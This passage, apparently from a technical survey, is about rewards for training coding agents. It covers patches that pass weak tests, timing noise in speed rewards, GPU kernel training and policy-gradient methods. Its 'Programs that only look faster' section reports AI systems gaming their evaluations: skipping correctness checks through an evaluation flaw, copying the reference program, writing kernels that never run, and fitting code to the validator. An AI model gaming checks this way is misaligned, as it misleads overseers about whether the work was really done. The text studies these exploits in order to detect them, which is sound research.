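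Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions. Such solutions are common even for small repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developer's code, some of them by changing a different place. Masud and colleagues treat similarity as a supplement to test results. They also describe gating another supplement, a model's score for good reasoning, so that it counts only if the code passes its tests.

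### Wrong patches that pass

Tests avoid this bias towards the developer's wording, but their results can be wrong too. Program repair researchers say a patch overfits if it passes the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

GenProg is the best-known case. A later, larger evaluation reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches and found correct ones for only two defects. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch gave the right output on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program finished without an error code. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output, 104 amounted to deleting functionality.

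Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a line or making a function return early. Kali found correct patches for three defects and test-passing patches for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg. They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed its bad patches, and it found no patches. The better tests removed the false successes but didn't make GenProg better at repair. A stricter test suite could likewise give a weak agent zero reward on every attempt, leaving it no successes to learn from.

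Repair tools for Java had the same problem. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) classified 11 of 84 test-passing patches as correct and 61 as incorrect.

Language-model agents do far better, but audits still find overfitting. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developer's, and 29.6% behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but were uncertain about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

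One of their examples resembles GenProg's deletions. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejected valid points when a setting called `evaluate` was off, because a check wrongly flagged their coordinates as imaginary. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. SymPy then accepted the valid points, but it also accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher error rate. Its stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, almost 20%, and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

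Some of these rejections depend on how one reads the task. In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to another program. The developer's patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches did not. These patches passed the original test, which used a text password, but fail the new one, which uses a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could call this either a missed bug or an unstated requirement.

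The gap is clearer in another Django task, whose tests check the output of `escape()` but never run the code that later processes URLs. According to *Probe to Generate* (2026), a patch can pass without a necessary change to that code.

Even a patch that behaves correctly may not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, as they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Some rejections were for bugs, and others were for style and code quality, which tests do not measure. The figure may not hold for current agents, because the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents had no chance to respond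 to the reviews.

### Correct patches that fail

The clearest evidence of the opposite error led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had released. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

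- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded particular implementation details. For example, tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one.
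- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) have serious flaws. These flaws matter most for the strongest models. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for much of the remaining 19.1%. A model that improves from 23% to 42% is less affected because it still has many sound tasks left to solve.

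OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had memorised some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's history. Over-strict tests make memorisation more useful, because a model that remembers the developer's patch can pass tests that an equally good solution written from scratch would fail.

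OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were also broken, and retracted the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others missed incomplete fixes. These flaws make the small gain that Mehta and colleagues measured on SWE-Bench Pro harder to interpret.

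METR found few wrongly rejected patches. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's result. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a valid patch, on tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. METR checked whether particular failed patches were valid, and most failed patches are wrong.

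### How each error distorts training

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the date parser. Two correctly check for blank text before splitting it, two correctly split it first, three make the narrow edit, and one changes nothing useful. With all-or-nothing scores, a simple training method subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

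The table shows the results for three test suites. The first is accurate. The second lacks the test on a blank string, so it accepts the narrow edit. The third includes a bad check that searches the code for `text.strip()`, so it accepts only the first two attempts.

| Attempts | Accurate tests | Missing test | Over-strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, check before splitting | +0.5 | +0.125 | +0.75 |
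| 2 correct, split first | +0.5 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| 3 with the narrow edit | −0.5 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| 1 with no useful change | −0.5 | −0.875 | −0.25 |

Because of the missing test, training encourages each narrow edit as much as each correct patch. Once the agent stops submitting useless changes, every attempt passes, and training on this task does nothing to correct the bug. The over-strict test causes training to discourage a correct solution as much as a wrong one. If the tests had instead required a function name that none of the eight attempts used, all would have scored zero, and the agent would have learned nothing.

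False passes do the most damage on hard tasks, where correct patches are rare. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, and b the share of correct patches that they reject. Then:

share of rewarded attempts that are wrong = (1 − p)a / [ (1 − p)a + p(1 − b) ]

A Datacurve audit, reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, gives realistic values for a and b. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. At these rates, about 10% of rewarded attempts are wrong when the agent solves half its tasks, and about 50% are wrong when it solves a tenth of them. The corresponding rates for Datacurve's own DeepSWE benchmark were 0.3% and 1.1%, which would reduce that 50% to about 3%. Datacurve has an interest in its own benchmark looking better, but the calculation shows why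 the rate of false passes has to be very low on hard tasks.

The formula treats errors as random. Random errors mostly add noise, which more attempts can average out. But when a test is missing, the suite accepts the same wrong patch every time, so more training only makes that patch more common. This can happen even when the agent isn't deliberately gaming the tests, since it may judge the narrow edit to be correct.

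### Making the verifier more accurate

The easiest improvement is to run each project's full existing test suite. This takes longer, but it would have caught the 7.8% of patches that Wang and colleagues found. The developer also has to check the program that reads the test results. Wu and colleagues describe an audit in which correcting that program alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

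Adding tests can catch more wrong patches. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests from the issue and the developer's patch, then add tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run. Next, the model wrote plausible but wrong patches, and a new test to reject each one that passed. For the date parser, it might try `if not text:`, find that this passes, and add a test whose input is three spaces. The method strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, at about $5 per task. Without the deliberately wrong patches, it strengthened the tests for 198.

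Added tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the developer's solution. They corrected these tests before calculating their main results. If they had excluded those 53 tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%. They suggest using the stronger tests as training rewards but have not tried it.

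The usual check on a new test is that it fails on the old code and passes on the developer's fix, but this is weak evidence that it will classify other patches correctly. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that also runs generated tests on a pool of other patches. In the best reported setup, the tests passed the usual check on 59% of tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every wrong one on only 9% of tasks. Anyone using new tests as a reward should therefore first try them on several correct and several wrong solutions. SWEPatchTest labels patches as correct or wrong using the original benchmarks' tests, so some labels are probably wrong.

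Running the tests more than once deals with random failures. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removes tasks with inconsistent tests before training, as Golubev and colleagues do. Another option is to rerun the tests when a patch fails. If a correct patch fails at random 5% of the time, allowing one rerun lowers this to 0.25%. But a wrong patch that passes at random 5% of the time will then pass almost 10% of the time. Repeated runs don't help when a test requires the wrong function name, because the test fails every time.

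Hiding the tests keeps the agent from writing code for particular inputs. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could revise its patches using generated tests, while other tests stayed hidden. Revision raised the number of patches that passed the visible tests from 229 to 251, but the number of these that failed the hidden tests also rose, from 50 to 64. Eight more patches therefore passed both sets of tests, and 14 more passed only the visible ones.

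Hidden tests still influence the agent if they determine its reward. The agent never reads them, but thousands of updates favour any patch that passes them, even a wrong one. To check whether passing patches work, a developer needs other tests that never affect the reward. Writing new tests for this is better than holding back existing ones. If the developer of the date parser held back the test on a blank string, for example, training would reward the narrow edit.

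## Rewarding measured speed

In some tasks, the agent has to make a program faster rather than correct it. Suppose the date library takes 200 milliseconds to read a file of dates, and a user wants it to run faster. An agent could make the library store dates it has already converted, read the digits from fixed positions, or move the main loop into C. The best choice depends on how often dates repeat, how regular their format is and which machine runs the code. Nobody knows the fastest possible version, so no expert's run can count as the correct one. But anyone can time the old and new versions, so optimisation is the clearest case for grading results.

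An expert's patch isn't an upper limit on speed. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from ten agents with those of expert developers on 450 optimisation tasks from real repositories. On 384 of the tasks, at least one agent's patch was as fast as the expert's or faster. A reward for similarity to the expert's patch could have penalised those patches.

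Speed can also separate attempts that all pass the tests, so an agent can keep learning from tasks that it always solves.

### From run times to a reward

A standard form of the reward is:

R = 1[all tests pass] × log(T_old / T_new)

The first factor is 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 otherwise. T_old and T_new are the run times before and after the change. With natural logarithms, cutting the date reader's run time from 200 ms to 100 ms gives a reward of 0.69, and increasing it from 200 ms to 400 ms gives −0.69. Successive gains add, so doubling the speed and then tripling it gives log 2 + log 3, the same as a sixfold gain in one step.

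Rewarding the plain ratio T_old / T_new gives rare, large gains much more weight than rewarding its logarithm. Suppose one agent makes each of ten programs twice as fast, while another makes one program 20 times as fast and slows the other nine to half speed. The average ratio is 2.0 for the first agent and 2.45 for the second, so the second scores higher despite slowing nine of the ten programs. With natural logarithms, the averages are 0.69 and −0.32, so the first agent scores higher.

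Under the logarithmic formula, a patch that fails the tests earns 0, while a correct patch that runs at half speed earns −0.69, so the agent earns more for breaking the program than for slowing it down. Developers can avoid this by adding a bonus for correctness, giving failed patches a negative score, or scoring every slowdown as 0.

Many developers also cap the reward. If a timing error makes a program look 1,000 times as fast, the reward is 1,000 when it equals the speedup ratio and 6.9 when it equals the ratio's natural logarithm. A cap limits the reward from such an error, but the agent then earns nothing extra for real improvements beyond the cap.

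### When noise hides the gain

The same program takes a different time on each run, because other processes compete for the processor and memory. Suppose the date reader's timings have a standard deviation of 10 ms, and the grader times each version 10 times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

√(10²/10 + 10²/10) ≈ 4.5 ms

The grader can't distinguish a 2% gain (4 ms) from chance, but it can easily detect a 10% gain (20 ms).

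More repeats help, but slowly. To detect the 2% gain four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, the grader needs about 100 timings of each version. For an update with 512 attempts, as in DeepSWE-Preview's training, timing the new versions alone would take almost three hours of machine time. Making the timings steadier is often more efficient, because the number of repeats needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. Reducing the standard deviation from 10 ms to 2 ms cuts the number of timings from 100 to about four.

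This is why training for speed uses isolated machines. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiled programs on ordinary processors and timed them on a separate pool of 128 graphics processors (GPUs). *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran only one task at a time on each GPU. Isolation doesn't remove every disturbance. A GPU's changing clock speed and power limits also distort timings, according to work cited in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026).

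Repeats also can't correct an error that affects every timing of one version. If another job starts just before the grader times the new program, all ten timings will be too slow. Alternating between the old and new versions spreads such disturbances over both. Occasional slow runs distort the median less than the mean. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) switched to the median because its run times varied by more than the 3% that its benchmark's original method assumed.

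Another safeguard is to count a program as faster only if it saves more than 5% of the run time, as Dai and colleagues do. With the date reader timed 10 times, an unchanged program would pass by luck about one time in 80, and a true 10% gain would pass about 99% of the time. A true 2% gain would pass only 9% of the time, so the agent would rarely get credit for it.

Without a threshold, training can reward luck. Suppose eight attempts all leave the date reader's speed unchanged. After 10 timings each, the luckiest will look about 2% faster than the group's average. Some training methods subtract the average score and divide by the spread of the scores, so they push the model towards the lucky attempt as strongly as towards a much faster program. With a threshold, the eight attempts will usually get the same score, so the lucky one gets no advantage.

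### Training models to write GPU kernels

Researchers rewarded speed before language models could write useful code. In 2019, AutoPhase trained a network to choose the order in which a compiler applies its optimisations, and rewarded it for reducing the clock cycles that the resulting circuit needed. A compiler's optimisations are designed to preserve what a program does, so the reward only had to measure speed. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev built sorting routines one assembly instruction at a time, so its reward had to cover correctness as well.

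Much of the recent work concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a GPU. The usual benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a program written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and must write kernels that compute the same output faster. Level 1 covers single operations, Level 2 sequences of operations, and Level 3 larger parts of networks.

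In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B on 180 of these tasks. The model wrote four successive versions of each kernel and saw the errors and timings in between. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus the ratio of PyTorch's run time to its own. On 100 other tasks, with 16 runs of eight versions each, the trained model, Kevin, produced a correct kernel for 82% of tasks, up from 56% before training. The average speed of its best kernel rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's, counting tasks without a correct kernel as zero. A single run averaged only 0.40 times PyTorch's speed, so beating PyTorch on average required taking the best of 128 kernels.

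CUDA-L1, another system from 2025, learns by comparing several versions of a kernel. Its results are hard to interpret because, as Dai and colleagues point out, its developers trained and tested it on the same KernelBench tasks. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a 2026 survey, says that its successor, CUDA-L2, reportedly beat NVIDIA's own matrix library on the workloads tested.

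Liu and colleagues found that a model can earn a speed reward with trivial improvements. They first trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate 8,000 runs by GPT-5, then trained them on a reward of 1 for correctness plus the speed ratio, capped at 3. The share of kernels faster than PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 20% faster stalled after about 100 steps. The model was replacing minor operations and leaving the slow ones unchanged. In one case, its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time.

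They therefore added a reward for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels and discarded most attempts where this share was small. On Level 2, the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's kernels that ran at least 20% faster than PyTorch rose from 5.6% after imitation to 20.0% after reinforcement learning.

Those figures depend heavily on the baseline. PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, in eager mode, but its built-in compiler, `torch.compile`, can optimise the whole program automatically. Of the 14-billion-parameter model's Level 2 kernels, 25.6% were at least 20% faster than eager mode, but only 1.9% were that much faster than the compiler's output. For GPT-5, the share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. An agent that learns to beat a slow baseline may produce code slower than what users can already get by turning on the compiler.

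Dai and colleagues included both baselines in their reward:

- −1 for a wrong kernel
- 1 for a correct kernel
- 2 for a correct kernel that is more than 5% faster than eager mode
- 3 for a correct kernel that is more than 5% faster than both eager mode and the compiler

Dai and colleagues trained Seed1.6, a 230-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, on 6,000 synthetic tasks, after removing any that closely resembled KernelBench. The trained model, CUDA Agent, beat the compiler on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks, compared with 27.2% before training and 66.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Its kernels were on average 2.11 times as fast as the compiler's. A version trained with the plain ratio as its reward beat the compiler on only 60.4% of tasks, and its kernels were 1.25 times as fast as the compiler's. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers and to operations that are easy to speed up,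 which distort the ratio. The two rewards differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the steps, the 5% threshold or the second baseline helped most.

The first training attempt collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues stabilized training partly with a warm start, in which the model first learned to imitate its own successful runs.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models for AMD's GPUs, gives a reward of 0.4 for code that compiles, another 1.0 if it is correct, and up to 1.5 for speed. The speed term is 0.375 × (log₂ s)², where s is the speed-up. Because the logarithm is squared, small gains add almost nothing to the reward (less than 0.01 for a kernel that is 10% faster), so timing noise matters less.

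The table applies these rules to five kernels. It leaves out Dr. Kernel's reward for the share of running time and assumes that CUDA Agent's two baselines are equally fast.

| Kernel | Log formula | Kevin | Dr. Kernel | CUDA Agent | AMDKernelVault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles but is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Correct, half as fast | −0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Correct, same speed | 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
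| Correct, twice as fast | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Correct, timed at 100 times as fast | 4.6 | 100.3 | 4 | 3 | 2.9 |

Under Kevin's rule, one timing error of this size would outweigh dozens of real improvements. The projects also differ on partial credit. *AMDKernelVault* describes the reward for compiling as important when correct kernels are rare, but when Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding compilation, their model wrote kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

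Results on other chips are weaker. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (October 2026) reported training a model to write Triton kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. The model produced correct kernels for 73% of Level 1 tasks, 35% of Level 2 and 20% of Level 3. None of the Level 3 kernels was faster than PyTorch's eager mode.

### Speed in whole repositories

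In a large project, the agent may first have to find out what is slow. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 optimisation tasks from 10 codebases. The agent gets a script to speed up, and succeeds if its patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speed-up. Leading agents solved fewer than 5% of the tasks when the benchmark launched in May 2025. By the end of April 2026, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2%.

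*SWE-Perf* (2025) has 140 tasks and times a project's existing unit tests. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks and times separate workloads, while the unit tests check correctness. To see how reliable the three benchmarks are, Chen and colleagues reran the developers' own patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median change in run time | Median spread between reruns | Faster in all 12 reruns | Met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 |
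|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | −54.2% | 3.8 points | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | −0.03% | 1.4 points | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | −56.0% | 2.4 points | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf has the steadiest timings of the three, but its gains are still smaller than the noise. Developers usually write unit tests to check behaviour, not to exercise slow code. An agent trained on such tasks would often be rewarded or penalised by chance. GSO's patches are clearly faster, and many fail its standard only because each selected test must keep a speed-up of at least 1.2 times, or 1.1 times for tasks with few tests.

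A benchmark's score also depends on how it combines results across tasks. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean, which gives very low values a lot of weight. If an agent matched the expert on 497 tasks but made no improvement on one that the expert sped up a thousandfold, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Averaging logarithms, as the standard reward does, would correspond to a score of 0.99.

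This explains some odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest SWE-fficiency score of the eight agents on both leaderboards, but it scored only 0.225, even though its median patch achieved 98.6% of the expert's speed-up. A single task carried a third of the weight in its score. GPT-5 came second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. These scores date from April 2026. The *SWE-fficiency* page on the tracking site LLM Stats lists a higher score, 0.348, for MiniMax M3 in June.

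The harness also affects the result. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 slow programs to improve. On the 11 tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in both harnesses, its average speed-up was 9.2 times in OpenCode and 7.8 in Codex. These are single runs, so part of the gap may be chance.

### Programs that only look faster

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used existing language models to search for faster kernels, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders soon timed the published kernels. According to a post that Dai and colleagues cite, one kernel with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was three times slower than the original. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

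Sakana AI confirmed this and acknowledged other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologised, strengthened its checks and said it would revise its paper.

The company's follow-up shows how much such flaws can inflate an average. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when the exploitable tasks were excluded. In some of those tasks, the correct output barely changed with the input, so a kernel could skip most of the computation and still pass.

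METR had identified about 40 flawed KernelBench tasks. CUDA Agent's results cover all 250 tasks, so its average speed-up may be inflated as well. Its lead over the compiler is more certain, because it was faster on 242 tasks. Even if all 40 flawed tasks were among those, it was faster on 202 of the other 210.

Sakana AI's system searched for kernels without training a model. During training, a model would learn to exploit the same flaws. Baronio and colleagues saw this with a smaller model, which copied the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace. It rarely wrote a correct kernel, so the copies were often the only attempts with a positive score. The researchers switched to a stronger model and gave zero to any kernel that called PyTorch's own functions.

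A patch can game timing in three general ways: reusing stored answers, skipping work, and interfering with the measurement. Stored answers are the hardest to judge, because caching is often good engineering. Suppose the grader times the date reader 10 times on the same file, and a patch saves the result after the first run. The other nine runs then take almost no time. The mean falls from 200 ms to about 20 ms and the median falls almost to zero, so using the median makes the problem worse. The patch helps users if they often reread the same file, but otherwise it speeds up only the test.

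Cui and colleagues propose that a real gain should survive when equivalent data replaces the test data. To check this for the date reader, the grader could time each run in a fresh process with a new file. Some agents in their experiment had worked out how the validator ran the program and fitted the code to it. The resulting speed-ups were so large that the researchers inspected the runs, discarded those results and repeated the tasks with stricter rules. They found this behaviour most often with GPT-5.5, although they inspected too few runs to estimate rates.

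The grader has to check what ran to catch skipped work. One of Liu and colleagues' models wrote a kernel, never called it, and skipped the real computation during the timed run. Their system now records which kernels run and rejects programs that run none of the model's own kernels. Without this check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps. Dai and colleagues compare outputs on five random inputs and use file permissions to keep the agent from changing the test and timing scripts.

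A kernel can also appear fast by moving its work outside the timed period. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) counters this by running each kernel inside a complete AI framework, where later steps need its output immediately. The timing program runs in a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

Reviewing the code is another check. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, it started with the archive's fastest supposedly correct kernel. If a review found gaming or mere calls to PyTorch, it rejected that kernel and moved on to the next fastest.

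GSO needed a similar review. Its instructions, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, tell agents not to optimise just for the example's inputs, but Shetty and Jain (2025) found that leading models still fitted their patches to the tests, removed features or exploited the evaluation code. GPT-5 now compares each successful patch with the expert's patch and the tests, and the majority of several independent verdicts determines whether the gain counts as real. GSO's leaderboard shows the score with and without the rejected patches.

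## Learning from a single score at the end of a run

Training has to use one number to update a model with billions of weights, whether that score comes from tests or from a time measurement. A run can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and the score doesn't show which ones mattered. The usual solution is to give every token in a run the same credit or blame, and to compare many runs to separate the useful steps from the rest.

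### From one number to an update

Training tries to raise the average score over all the runs that the model might produce:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and P_θ(τ) is the probability that the model produces run τ. The trainer needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The score of a given run does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change: ∇J = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ).
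2. Nobody can sum over every possible run. But ∇P = P × ∇log P, which turns the sum into an average over runs that the model actually produces: ∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) ]. The trainer can estimate this average by sampling runs.
3. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's tokens and of the outputs its commands received. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the outputs do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient.
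4. Subtracting a constant b from every score changes nothing on average. All the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so E[ ∇log P_θ(τ) ] = 0.

The result is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ (R(τ) − b) × Σ ∇log π_θ(token | everything before it) ]

The inner sum covers only the tokens the agent wrote. With pass-or-fail scores and b = 0, the estimate is the gradient for imitating the model's own passing runs, so rejection fine-tuning is close to one round of reinforcement learning without a baseline. Setting b to the average score makes the estimate less noisy and gives failing runs a negative weight, so the model learns from them too.

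### Comparing runs of the same task

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the score. The critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without one. It samples G runs of the same task and calculates each run's advantage from the group:

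A_i = (R_i − mean of the G scores) / (standard deviation of the G scores)

Suppose two of eight runs on the date parser pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. Each passing run gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each failing run gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. Other results give other values:

| Runs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing run | Advantage of each failing run |
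|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, which suits hard tasks, but it penalizes a rare failure just as strongly, even if the only cause was a test that fails at random.

The trainer applies a run's advantage to every token the model wrote and to no others. Including the tokens the model read would also push it to predict the outputs of its commands. *QwenGyre* (2026), a system for training agents on very long tasks, includes a token only if the policy produced it during the run.

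Every step in a passing run gets the same +1.73, whether it was a detour or the key insight. But the scores for steps that occur equally often in good and bad runs tend to cancel out. If all eight runs begin with the same search for `parse_date`, the scores for that search add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about zero. If both passing runs and one failing run test the function on three spaces, the scores for that test add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9.

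The same pattern can arise by chance. If both passing runs happened to list the project's folders and no failing run did, that habit would also get +3.5, and only more groups could show that it makes no difference. Golubev and colleagues therefore describe spreading one advantage over thousands of tokens as noisy and inefficient, and many later papers try to assign credit to individual steps instead.

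A single score at the end of a run provides little information to learn from, at most one bit if the run can only pass or fail. Mehta and colleagues give this as a reason why adjusting a small set of added weights can work as well as retraining the whole model.

### Reusing runs without moving too far

Runs are expensive, so trainers usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that produced the runs. PPO and GRPO track the change in each token's probability with a ratio:

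ρ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)

They then maximise the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where clip keeps the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old model gave a token in a passing run a 10% chance. Once the chance exceeds 12%, raising it further with this batch doesn't increase the objective.

These limits favour tokens the model is already likely to produce. A token with a 60% chance can gain 12 percentage points before it reaches the limit, while one with a 1% chance can gain only 0.2. Over many updates, the model may stop producing alternatives. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore lets a token's probability rise by a larger proportion than it can fall.

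DAPO also changes how much long runs count. GRPO averages over the tokens within each run, so if two failing runs have 2,000 and 20,000 tokens, each token in the longer run gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. Together AI notes that this makes incorrect responses longer. DAPO averages over all tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally. For DeepSWE-Preview, Together AI divided by a fixed constant instead of the run's length, which also stops long failures from getting a smaller penalty per token.

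Developers disagree about whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation. In groups of eight runs, a group with one pass has 44% as much total weight as a group with four passes if the division is omitted, and 66% if it is included. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to tasks that nearly all runs pass or nearly all fail. Together AI and *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, drop the division to avoid this bias, while Golubev and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues keep it. The first two also compare each run with the average of the other runs instead of the whole group, which multiplies every advantage by 8/7 in a group of eight.

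Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Mehta and colleagues used, replaces the token ratios with one ratio per run:

s = ( P_θ(run) / P_old(run) )^(1/n)

Both probabilities cover only the n tokens the model wrote, so s is the geometric mean of those tokens' probability ratios. If one token in 10,000 becomes three times as likely and the rest stay the same, s rises by about 0.01%. This averaging helps with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts. A small update can change which experts a token passes through and make its ratio jump.

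*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) deals with the same problem by recording which experts each token used during the run and reusing them in training. DeepSeek found this crucial for keeping such models stable.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all G runs pass or all fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a task that the agent passes with chance q, the probability of such a group is:

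q^G + (1 − q)^G

With eight runs per task, the chance that every run fails is 43% when the success rate q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05. In an update with 64 tasks at q = 0.05, about 42 groups would provide no learning signal, wasting about 340 of the 512 runs. Raising the group size G to 16 lowers the 66% to 44% but doubles the compute per task.

*SWE-Master* made 3 to 12 attempts at each task in four public collections and found that, for most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

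The simplest response is to drop these groups, as DAPO does. *MintAct* (2026), which trains agents that work from screenshots, generates extra groups and keeps those with mixed results. This keeps the size of each update steady, but the dropped runs still take as much compute to generate as the others.

Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, as Chen and colleagues did with SWE-Universe, avoids more of the waste. Training on their selection raised the SWE-Bench Multilingual score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

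Partial credit, such as the gated fraction, also reduces the number of these groups, because it can rank runs that all fail.

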